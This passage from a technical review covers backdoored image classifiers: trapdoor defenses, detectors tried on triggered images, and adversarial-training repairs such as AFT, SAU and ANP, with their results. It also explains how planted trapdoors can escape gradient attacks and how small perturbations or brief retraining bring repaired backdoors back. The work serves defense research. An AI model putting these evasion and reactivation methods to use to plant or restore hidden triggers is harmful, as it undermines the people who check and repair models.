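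The transformer results didn't show whether a trigger's faintness or its spread across the image mattered more. The trapdoor helps separate the two because it is faint but confined to a small area. Its results suggest that a trigger doesn't have to cover the image for perturbations to activate its mechanism. But the trapdoor experiments used convolutional networks and targeted attacks, while the transformer experiments used untargeted attacks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

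Attacks designed specifically against trapdoors defeated the basic version of the defense, and Shan and colleagues acknowledge that it has "significant vulnerabilities". Perturbations tend to exploit a planted shortcut, but they do not have to, because the network still has other weaknesses, such as the ordinary airplane feature that B exploits in the toy network.

### A planted shortcut that attacks ignore

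Even a standard attack can miss a trapdoor that works perfectly. Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, demonstrated this by building a network from three parts:

M(x) = D(x) · W(x) + (1 − D(x)) · C(x)

C is an ordinary classifier, D estimates the probability that the image contains a trapdoor pattern, and W identifies the class that the pattern belongs to. D is close to 0 on a clean image, so M outputs C's answer, and close to 1 on an image with a pattern, so M outputs the trapdoor's class. M therefore satisfies the trapdoor training objective.

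An attack follows the gradient, which for this network is

∇M = (1 − D)∇C + D∇W + (W − C)∇D

Near a clean image, D is almost 0, so the ∇W term nearly vanishes. If D is also flat there, as the output of a confident detector usually is, the last term vanishes too, leaving ∇C, the gradient of the ordinary classifier. The attack then finds the same perturbations as it would in a network without trapdoors. When Zhang and colleagues attacked such a network, the perturbations did not depend on the trapdoors, and their detector failed to detect them.

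Zhang and colleagues built this network by hand, and ordinary poisoning wouldn't produce this exact network. But it confirms that even a backdoor with a high attack success rate must affect the gradient at clean images for PGD to follow it. This could be one reason some backdoored transformers respond to nearly every triggered image while PGD hardly moves their activations along the backdoor direction.

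Zhang and colleagues then designed a defense that builds in this condition. They add the output of a watermark decoder to the class scores. The decoder is a network that measures how strongly an image contains each of several hidden patterns. Any change that raises the score of class k then tends to raise the measured strength of pattern k. On CIFAR-10, their detector caught all untargeted PGD examples at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 99.9% of them at a rate of 0.5%.

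### Adversarial-example detectors applied to triggers

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, tested detectors for adversarial examples on triggered images. They used the BadNets method to plant backdoors in networks that classify digits, traffic signs and the faces of 83 celebrities. The triggers on the digits and signs were white squares, and those on the faces were either a square or a watermark across the whole picture. They compared the triggered images with adversarial examples from the C&W attack.

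Four detectors worked on both kinds of image:

- Model mutation adds random noise to the weights of 100 copies of the network and counts how many copies change their prediction.
- The activation-space detector trains a simple classifier on the activations of each layer and checks whether the predicted class changes from one layer to the next. If pᵢ is the usual rate of such changes at layer i, an image adds log(pᵢ) to its score when its class changes there and log(1 − pᵢ) when it doesn't. With pᵢ = 0.02, these are −3.9 and −0.02, so a few unusual changes lower the score sharply.
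- Kernel density estimation measures how close an image's features in the last hidden layer are to those of real images of the predicted class.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality compares an image's distances to its nearest neighbours among such real images, across several layers.

Jin and colleagues report each result as an AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In each cell, the first figure is for adversarial examples and the second is for triggered images.

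| Task and trigger | Model mutation | Activation space | Kernel density | Local dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, square | 0.98 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| Traffic signs, square | 0.94 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.99 |
| Faces, square | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.88 |
| Faces, watermark | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.76 |

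Triggered images were easier to detect than adversarial examples in 10 of the 16 comparisons, although the detectors were designed for adversarial examples. The watermark was the hardest trigger to detect for three of the four detectors. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the watermark spreading over the whole image.

### Unusual activations without a shared mechanism

Jin and colleagues propose that adversarial and backdoored images share two traits. In early layers, their activations resemble those of their original class and move to the wrong class only in later layers. Near the output, their activations also differ from those of real images of the class the network assigns to them.

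Neither trait requires a shared mechanism. In the toy network, a perturbation that changed the clean cat's activations to (0.5, 6, 0) would exaggerate the ordinary airplane feature and leave the trigger feature at zero. The perturbed cat would be 4.0 from the real airplane, and the triggered cat is 4.1 from it. A detector based on distance would flag both, although their displacements are at right angles. The trapdoor detector is more informative because it measures similarity to one known mechanism, whereas these four measure only how far activity departs from normal.

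Model mutation even depends on a difference between the attacks. Adversarial examples usually lie close to a class boundary, so the detector can find them by adding a little noise to the weights, which changes their labels but not those of clean images. Triggered images lie far from the boundary, so to catch them Jin and colleagues had to add enough noise to change the labels of most clean images and then look for images whose labels stayed the same.

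Detectors that alter the input tend to fail on triggers for the same reason. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours or smooths the image, then checks whether the prediction changes. Region-based classification adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the most common predicted label. Both can undo a fragile adversarial perturbation, but a white-square trigger survives, so the network still predicts the target class.

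### What later work adds

The 2020 detector results may not hold for other kinds of trigger, because three of the four tested were visible squares. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that detectors tuned to compact patches can fail badly on blended triggers or on triggers that differ from image to image. The weaker 2020 results for the watermark had already suggested this. The weight-based detector of Karayalçin and colleagues has the opposite weakness, since it misses patches.

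*DetectViT* (2026) found a similar division inside vision transformers, where each layer has several attention heads that determine which parts of the image to combine. A patch trigger makes the heads converge on the same region, which gives a clear signal. This signal failed completely with a blended trigger, so the detector needed a separate one based on variation in the entropy of attention (a measure of how widely attention is spread). If triggers produce such different activity, adversarial perturbations can't resemble all of them equally.

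*Mad research update*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, includes an exploratory test on adversarial images. The group had mainly used its detectors on language models trained to answer differently depending on a name in the prompt, so the name acted much like a backdoor trigger. One detector measures how far an input's activations lie from the normal average, allowing for how much normal activations vary in each direction. It separated adversarial from ordinary images with an AUC of about 0.8 in a standard classifier, but did no better than chance in one trained to resist such attacks. So how well such a detector works may depend on how the network was trained as well as on the attack.

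*HoneypotNet* (2025) also uses the bait idea, to protect networks against copying. The owner takes a universal adversarial perturbation and fine-tunes an added output layer to tie the perturbation to a target class. Anyone who trains a copy on the network's outputs should then copy the backdoor too. Because the same pattern starts as an adversarial perturbation and becomes a trigger, the copies would be useful for testing whether a backdoor reuses an existing weakness.

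## Adversarial training as a remedy for backdoors

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, usually to make it resist adversarial attacks. If the adversarial examples of a backdoored network activate the same mechanism as the trigger, this training should also weaken the backdoor.

Niu and colleagues reason that a network learns a backdoor because triggered images always have the target label during training. Adversarial examples are made from images of many classes and keep their correct labels. If they resemble triggered images inside the network, training on them is much like training on triggered images with correct labels, which should break the link between the trigger and the target class.

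The toy network shows how this could work. Suppose the airplane score is h2 + w·h3, where poisoning has set w to 1. Adversarial example A, with features (1, 0, 2), has a cat score of 1 and an airplane score of 2w. If training changes only w, it must lower w below 0.5 for the network to label A "cat." The triggered cat, (2, 0, 3), then has an airplane score below 1.5 and a cat score of 2, so the network labels it "cat" too, even though training never included a triggered image.

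### Fine-tuning on adversarial examples

Niu and colleagues call the simplest version of this repair adversarial fine-tuning, or AFT. The defender has the backdoored network and a small set of clean images, and takes three steps:

1. Run an untargeted attack on the network for each clean image.
2. Fine-tune the network on the resulting adversarial examples, with the correct labels.
3. Fine-tune it again on the original clean images, to recover accuracy lost in step 2.

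The natural comparison is plain fine-tuning, which uses only the clean images. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when the clean images amount to about 5% of the training set. Each cell gives the ASR, then accuracy on clean images.

| Backdoor | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning | AFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% / 94.7% | 6.53% / 85.8% | 1.09% / 94.2% |
| Blended | 100% / 94.6% | 11.31% / 87.5% | 0.93% / 94.0% |
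| SIG | 98.96% / 94.8% | 4.14% / 87.3% | 1.39% / 93.4% |
| Input-Aware | 99.24% / 94.7% | 8.77% / 94.0% | 1.12% / 93.0% |
| WaNet | 99.50% / 94.2% | 12.80% / 93.4% | 0.46% / 94.3% |

Plain fine-tuning removes most of each backdoor. It lowers the average ASR from 99.5% to 8.7%, and AFT lowers it to 1.0%. The adversarial examples therefore account for less than a tenth of the total reduction on this dataset, though AFT also preserves accuracy much better for three of the five backdoors.

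The adversarial examples help more where plain fine-tuning fails. On the ten ImageNet classes, plain fine-tuning left the ASR at 95.8% for BadNets and 63.6% for SIG, while AFT reduced it to 1.7% and 0.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, Mu and colleagues reduced WaNet's ASR to 77.5% with plain fine-tuning and to 5.3% with adversarial examples. But with a Blended trigger on the same dataset, plain fine-tuning did slightly better, at 1.0% against 1.2%.

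The ImageNet result for BadNets fits poorly with the proposed explanation. Perturbations of backdoored vision transformers showed little alignment with the BadNets direction, yet AFT improved on plain fine-tuning by 94 percentage points for this trigger. The results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different networks and attack limits. But the size of AFT's benefit is not a reliable measure of how much perturbations and triggers overlap.

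AFT also trains the network in two rounds. A fairer control would replace the adversarial examples in the first round with equally noisy images that don't fool the network. If those images removed the backdoor as well, the extra training or the noise would explain the result.

### Repairing a network without clean data

A defender may have only images from the original training set, some of which carry the trigger. Niu and colleagues extend AFT to this case with Progressive Unified Defense (PUD), which alternates between repairing the network and cleaning the data.

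PUD starts by removing suspicious images with SPECTRE, an existing statistical filter. It then applies both rounds of AFT and averages the repaired network with earlier versions:

ηₜ₊₁ = α·ηₜ + (1 − α)·θₜ₊₁

θ denotes the newly repaired network's weights, η is their running average, and α is 0.99 in the first steps and 0.999 later. PUD uses the averaged network to help find the remaining poisoned images. The original network assigns a triggered image to the target class, while a repaired network tends to assign it to the class of the object it shows, so PUD flags images on which the two networks' class scores disagree. Finally, PUD trains the network not to give the flagged images the target label, with a penalty that limits how far the weights move.

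On CIFAR-10, PUD lowered the ASR of the five backdoors to between 0.3% and 1.4%, with accuracy between 92.0% and 94.1%. This is about as good as AFT, and PUD doesn't need a clean dataset. However, the result is weaker evidence about adversarial examples, because PUD's last step trains on real triggered images. In a test with a Blended backdoor, the 2022 version of the method reached an ASR of 1.15% without this step and 0.48% with it.

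As the backdoor disappears, fine-tuning on adversarial examples becomes ordinary adversarial training, so PUD should also protect against adversarial attacks. Under a PGD attack on CIFAR-10, a normally trained network classified 0.01% of images correctly, an adversarially trained one 77.5% and a PUD network 76.1%. On clean images, the PUD network was more accurate than the adversarially trained one (92.3% vs. 89.5%). But the protection varies considerably with the conditions, and in the Blended test PUD's accuracy under attack was only 59.4%.

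### Selecting the adversarial examples that matter

Many adversarial examples of a backdoored network are unrelated to the backdoor, and training on all of them can reduce accuracy for little benefit. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method, SAU, that trains only on shared adversarial examples, which are those that fool the backdoored network and the network being repaired into the same wrong class.

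Removing every adversarial example shared by the original and repaired networks would also remove every triggered image that still works, provided the trigger's change to the image is within the limit set for perturbations. A triggered image that still works makes both networks predict the target class. It is therefore a shared adversarial example, meaning an image altered within that limit that fools both networks in the same way.

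Wei and colleagues express this as a pair of inequalities:

R_bd ≤ R_sub ≤ R_adv

R_bd is the share of triggered images that the repaired network assigns to the target class. R_adv is the share of images for which at least one permitted perturbation causes an error. R_sub lies between them because, for images on which the trigger originally worked, it counts only perturbations that fool both the original and repaired networks in the same way. For other images, it counts any successful perturbation.

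The inequalities hold whatever happens inside the networks. They require a triggered image to be one of the permitted perturbed images, but it need not activate the same features as the perturbations a search finds. SAU could therefore work even in a network where ordinary PGD perturbations and the trigger use separate mechanisms.

In practice, SAU alternates between two steps. The search step looks for a perturbation that raises the loss of both networks while keeping their predicted probabilities similar. The repair step then trains on the clean images with their labels and adds a penalty for each perturbed image:

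L = −log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the network being repaired gives to the wrong class chosen by the original network. The penalty is 2.3 when p is 0.9 but only 0.1 when p is 0.1. It applies only if the perturbation fooled the original network, and shifting probability from that wrong class to any other class reduces it, whether or not the other class is correct.

With a clean dataset of 5% of the training images, SAU reduced the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 95.0% to 1.5% for BadNets, from 99.9% to 6.1% for Blended and from 98.3% to 1.3% for Input-Aware. Accuracy on clean images changed by between −2.5 and +0.9 percentage points for these three attacks. When half of the training images were poisoned with Blended, the ASR after SAU was 4.6%.

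A low ASR doesn't mean that the repaired network classifies triggered images correctly. For the Blended network on Tiny-ImageNet, SAU reduced the ASR from 99.7% to 0.06%, but the network classified only 25.3% of triggered images correctly, compared with 50.3% of clean ones. The overlay may hide part of the object, and the penalty allows any class except the one the original network chose, so many triggered images ended up in a class that was neither the correct one nor the attacker's target.

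#### What the selection adds

Wei and colleagues tested SAU's two steps separately on Tiny-ImageNet by replacing each with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training. The table shows the ASR after 20 epochs for BadNets, Blended and LF, whose trigger is a smooth, low-frequency pattern.

| Search | Repair step | BadNets | Blended | LF | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared examples | SAU | 0.27% | 0.02% | 0.72% | 51% |
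| Shared examples | Ordinary | 0.30% | 1.77% | 0.17% | 37–38% |
| Ordinary examples | SAU | 28.57% | 69.22% | 68.65% | 53% |
| Ordinary examples | Ordinary | 2.48% | 38.03% | 13.68% | 46–47% |

The second and fourth rows use the same repair step, so comparing them isolates the effect of the search. Switching from ordinary to shared adversarial examples cut the ASR of Blended from 38% to under 2%. If every adversarial example activated the backdoor, the choice of examples would hardly matter. These results fit better with partial overlap, in which some perturbations exploit the backdoor and many don't.

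The difference may have another cause. An ordinary search attacks only the network under repair, so it finds new weaknesses as training changes the weights. The shared search must also fool the original backdoored network, whose weights stay fixed, so it keeps finding weaknesses that network had from the start. These include ordinary weaknesses as well as the backdoor.

#### Triggers outside the perturbation limit

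SAU failed against WaNet on Tiny-ImageNet, although it worked on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues let each perturbation change a pixel value by at most 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest change from WaNet's warping averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 but 0.348 on Tiny-ImageNet. Wei and colleagues conclude that this kind of repair may fail when the trigger lies outside the set of permitted perturbations.

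That can't be the whole explanation, because SAU's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover the BadNets trigger either. The trigger is a white block, which changes dark pixels by almost the full range, far more than 0.2. Yet SAU reduced its ASR from 100% to 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, so training on perturbations too small to reproduce the patch somehow made the network stop responding to it. The perturbations may have partly activated the patch detector, or the training may have strengthened the network's use of the rest of the image.

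### Perturbing neurons instead of pixels

Pixel perturbations have to pass through the early layers before they can affect a neuron that responds to a trigger. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, skip this step by perturbing the neurons themselves. They multiply each neuron's weights and bias by numbers close to 1, so its output becomes

h = φ( (1 + δ)·w·a + (1 + ξ)·b )

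where a is the activations of the layer below. A PGD-style search picks δ and ξ for every neuron, within a fixed limit, to raise the loss on clean images. The network is the same for all images, so one set of changes has to work on all of them.

Wu and Wang ran this search on three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: one clean, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an Input-Aware backdoor. Both backdoors targeted class 0. At every limit they tried, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one. The backdoored networks assigned most of the images they misclassified to class 0, although none contained a trigger. The clean network most often misclassified images as a different class, such as class 3, and assigned a much smaller share to class 0.

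A neuron tied to the trigger may be almost inactive on clean images until larger weights and a larger bias activate it. Small changes may be enough because their effects compound from layer to layer. Ignoring normalisation, a signal that grows by a factor of 1.4 in each of five layers ends up 5.4 times as strong.

Adversarial neuron pruning, or ANP, removes the neurons that this search exploits. It gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 and chooses the masks to minimise

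α · L(clean network with masks) + (1 − α) · max L(masked network under neuron noise)

The first loss keeps the network accurate on clean images, and the second makes it stable under the worst noise the search can find. ANP then deletes the neurons whose masks fall below a threshold. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so a few images are enough to choose the masks.

With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, ANP reduced the ASR from 99.97% to 0.45% for BadNets, from 100% to 0.46% for Blended and from 98.5% to 0.9% for Input-Aware. Plain fine-tuning on the same images left the ASR for Blended at 47.2%. A higher learning rate brought it down to 10.2% but reduced accuracy by almost six percentage points. BAN, the 2024 repair method that Abad and colleagues tested, also perturbs neurons but retrains the network instead of pruning it.

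The pruning results are better causal evidence than any of the activation comparisons. Noise in the neurons pushes clean images into the target class, and deleting the neurons most sensitive to that noise disables the trigger. In these networks, then, neuron noise and the trigger seem to rely on some of the same neurons. But the noise can raise any neuron's output directly, while a pixel perturbation can do so only if some small change to the image affects that neuron, so the result doesn't establish that ordinary adversarial examples use those neurons too.

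### How much the results depend on the test

Published ASRs after repair vary so much between studies that the methods are hard to rank. The table shows the ASR after ANP on CIFAR-10 in three studies, all of which used versions of ResNet-18.

| Backdoor | Wu and Wang, 500 clean images | Niu and colleagues, about 2,500 | Wei and colleagues, about 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.45% | 1.66% | 4.88% |
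| Blended | 0.46% | 1.81% | 84.88% |
| SIG | 0.28% | 1.27% | 36.42% |
| Input-Aware | 0.88% | 1.36% | 1.32% |

ANP nearly removes the Blended backdoor in two of the studies and leaves most of it in the third, which gave the method five times as many clean images as its inventors used. Results vary just as widely for fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the network. It left WaNet's ASR at 99.4% in Niu and colleagues' test but reduced it to 1.1% in Wei and colleagues'. Whether pruning can disable WaNet therefore depends heavily on the network and settings.

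Each paper's own method comes out at or near the top of its comparison. Wei and colleagues took the attacks and most settings from BackdoorBench, a shared benchmark, which makes the tests easier to repeat. But using a shared benchmark doesn't guarantee that each defense was tuned well for the network being tested, and ANP has several settings to tune, including the noise limit and the pruning threshold. All the results are for convolutional networks. AFT and SAU might work very differently in vision transformers, where the alignment between perturbations and the backdoor direction varied so much with the trigger.

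### When the training data still contain the trigger

Adversarial training may also make backdoors harder to prevent. According to Wei and colleagues, Weng and colleagues (2020) found that when a network trains from scratch on poisoned data, increasing its robustness to adversarial examples may make it more vulnerable to backdoors. AFT's success does not necessarily contradict this finding, because its training data do not pair the trigger with the target class, as the poisoned data do.

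In AFT, every image is clean and correctly labeled, so the training doesn't reward the network for following the trigger. When a network is adversarially trained from scratch on poisoned data, the triggered images are also perturbed but keep their target labels. The network then has to predict the target class even when the perturbation has weakened the evidence for it.

In the toy network, suppose the attack changes the triggered cat from (2, 0, 3) to (2.5, 0, 2). Its cat score is then 2.5 and its airplane score is 2w. Since its poisoned label is "airplane", training has to raise w above 1.25, whereas training on example A with the label "cat" pushed w below 0.5. The label alone determines whether the same procedure strengthens or weakens the trigger's influence.

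The trade-off should also depend on the type of trigger. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns that an attack can easily change. A large patch survives the attack, so it becomes an even more reliable clue by comparison. A faint trigger should be harder to learn because the attack can erase it. If this reasoning is right, the trade-off should be worse for visible patches than for triggers that fit within ε.

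The results for PUD and its earlier version, Progressive Backdoor Erasing (PBE), show the effect of leftover poisoned images. For both methods, the data used to repair CIFAR-10 networks was a sample of the training data that contained 500 triggered images.

| Backdoor | Triggered images missed, PBE | ASR after PBE | Triggered images missed, PUD | ASR after PUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 45 | 3.41% | 1 | 1.44% |
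| Blended | 17 | 1.15% | 0 | 0.55% |
| SIG | 27 | 3.53% | 0 | 0.31% |

The more triggered images a filter missed, the more of the backdoor generally survived. PUD also averages networks and trains against the flagged images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missed images. But in the preprint, where PBE used the whole training set, the ASR for BadNets was 11.3%, compared with 1.1% with clean data. Mu and colleagues explain that a few poisoned images are enough to plant a backdoor with a visible trigger, so even a small number of missed images can undo part of the repair.

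A defender who trains on untrusted data therefore has to find the triggered images, or correct their labels, before adversarial training can help. Someone who receives a trained network and has a few trustworthy images faces an easier problem, even though the network already contains the backdoor.

### Why a successful repair doesn't prove a shared mechanism

Adversarial training changes how a network uses many features, and some of those changes can disable a trigger by accident. AFT's success is therefore weak evidence that adversarial examples activate the backdoor, although that idea motivated the method.

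In the toy network, training on an adversarial example that doesn't involve the trigger feature can remove the backdoor's effect. Example B, with features (0.5, 1.5, 0), is one such example. Suppose training on B with the label "cat" makes the network rely more on the cat feature, so that the cat score becomes u·h1. For the network to label B "cat", 0.5u must exceed 1.5, so u must be greater than 3. The triggered cat then has a cat score above 6 and an airplane score of 3, so the network labels it "cat". Real airplanes, with h1 at 0, keep their label.

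This could happen in real networks because triggered images usually keep the evidence for their original class, as ablation and attacks on triggered images both showed. Anything that makes the network weigh this evidence more heavily will weaken the trigger. This would also explain why AFT and SAU work against visible patches that small perturbations can't reproduce.

A better test would divide the adversarial examples of one backdoored network into two groups of equal size and fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each. The first group would contain examples that reached the target class with activations shifted along the backdoor direction, and the second would contain examples that reached other classes without such a shift. If only the first group removed the backdoor, the shared activations would probably be responsible. If both groups worked equally well, adversarial training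 would be working through a more general mechanism. Many examples in the second group would need to come from the same original classes as the first, so that the groups differed only in how the perturbations worked.

### Backdoors that return after repair

A low ASR may also overstate how much of the backdoor a repair has removed. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by briefly retraining repaired networks on 1,000 images. Most of these images were clean, and the number with triggers was less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor, or fewer than 25 for a CIFAR-10 network with a 5% poisoning rate.

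After five epochs of retraining, networks repaired with ANP had regained an average attack success rate of about 82%, and those repaired with FST, a fine-tuning method, about 85%. The same retraining barely planted a backdoor in clean networks, so the repaired networks must have kept something that made the trigger easy to relearn. Using adversarial perturbations in a repair doesn't prevent this problem, since I-BAU, which searches for universal adversarial perturbations and trains the network to ignore them, also failed.

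Min and colleagues did achieve one lasting repair by fine-tuning some backdoored networks on correctly labeled images that carried the real trigger, a method they call exact purification. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5%, the average ASR was 1.3% after this repair and still only 2.2% after the retraining. A defender normally can't do this without knowing the trigger, but it shows what a thorough repair looks like.

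#### Perturbations that reactivate the trigger

Min and colleagues also tried to bring the backdoor back without changing the repaired network's weights. They trained a small generator network to perturb each image by at most 16/255, so that the repaired network would respond to the perturbed image as the retrained network responds to the original.

At first, the perturbations also fooled clean networks, much as ordinary adversarial examples would. Min and colleagues therefore added a penalty for perturbations that worked on a network repaired by exact purification, which served as a substitute for a clean one. The resulting perturbations raised the attack success rate on triggered images by an average of 66 percentage points across five repair methods. They had little effect on clean images, or on clean networks even when the image carried the trigger.

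These results are more informative than the high success rates that Abad and colleagues found for perturbations of repaired networks, because they include clean networks as a control. The generator was trained not to succeed on networks without a backdoor, so its low success rate on them is partly by design. But the perturbations needed both the trigger and a network that had once been backdoored, which ordinary adversarial weaknesses can't easily explain. Part of the response to the trigger had survived the repairs, but it was too weak to change the label without the perturbation.

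#### How far a repair moves the weights

To see why most repairs didn't last, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of its backdoored original:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W_backdoored + t·W_repaired

The mixture is the repaired network at t = 1 and the backdoored network at t = 0. For most repair methods, the attack success rate (ASR) rose back above 20% by the time t fell below 0.5. With exact purification, it stayed at or below 2% until t fell below 0.2. Min and colleagues conclude that most methods stop at the first solution with a low ASR, which lies too close to the backdoored network.

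Their own method, path-aware minimization, is designed to move the weights farther from the backdoored network. At each step, it shifts the current weights back towards the backdoored network, computes the gradient there and applies it to the current weights. It trains on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger. After the retraining test, the average ASR was 4.6% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5%, and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, where the ASR for SSBA recovered to 14.3%. The effect of simply fine-tuning on the reconstructed triggers had not lasted, even though they were much closer to the real trigger than an arbitrary adversarial example would be.

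Min and colleagues did not test AFT, PUD or SAU, but the retraining test would suit AFT particularly well. AFT trains on adversarial examples with correct labels, which is meant to imitate exact purification, or training on triggered images with correct labels. If the imitation is close, a network repaired with AFT should also resist the retraining. If the backdoor came back as readily as it did after ANP, the adversarial examples would have suppressed the trigger's effect without removing what the network had learned about it.
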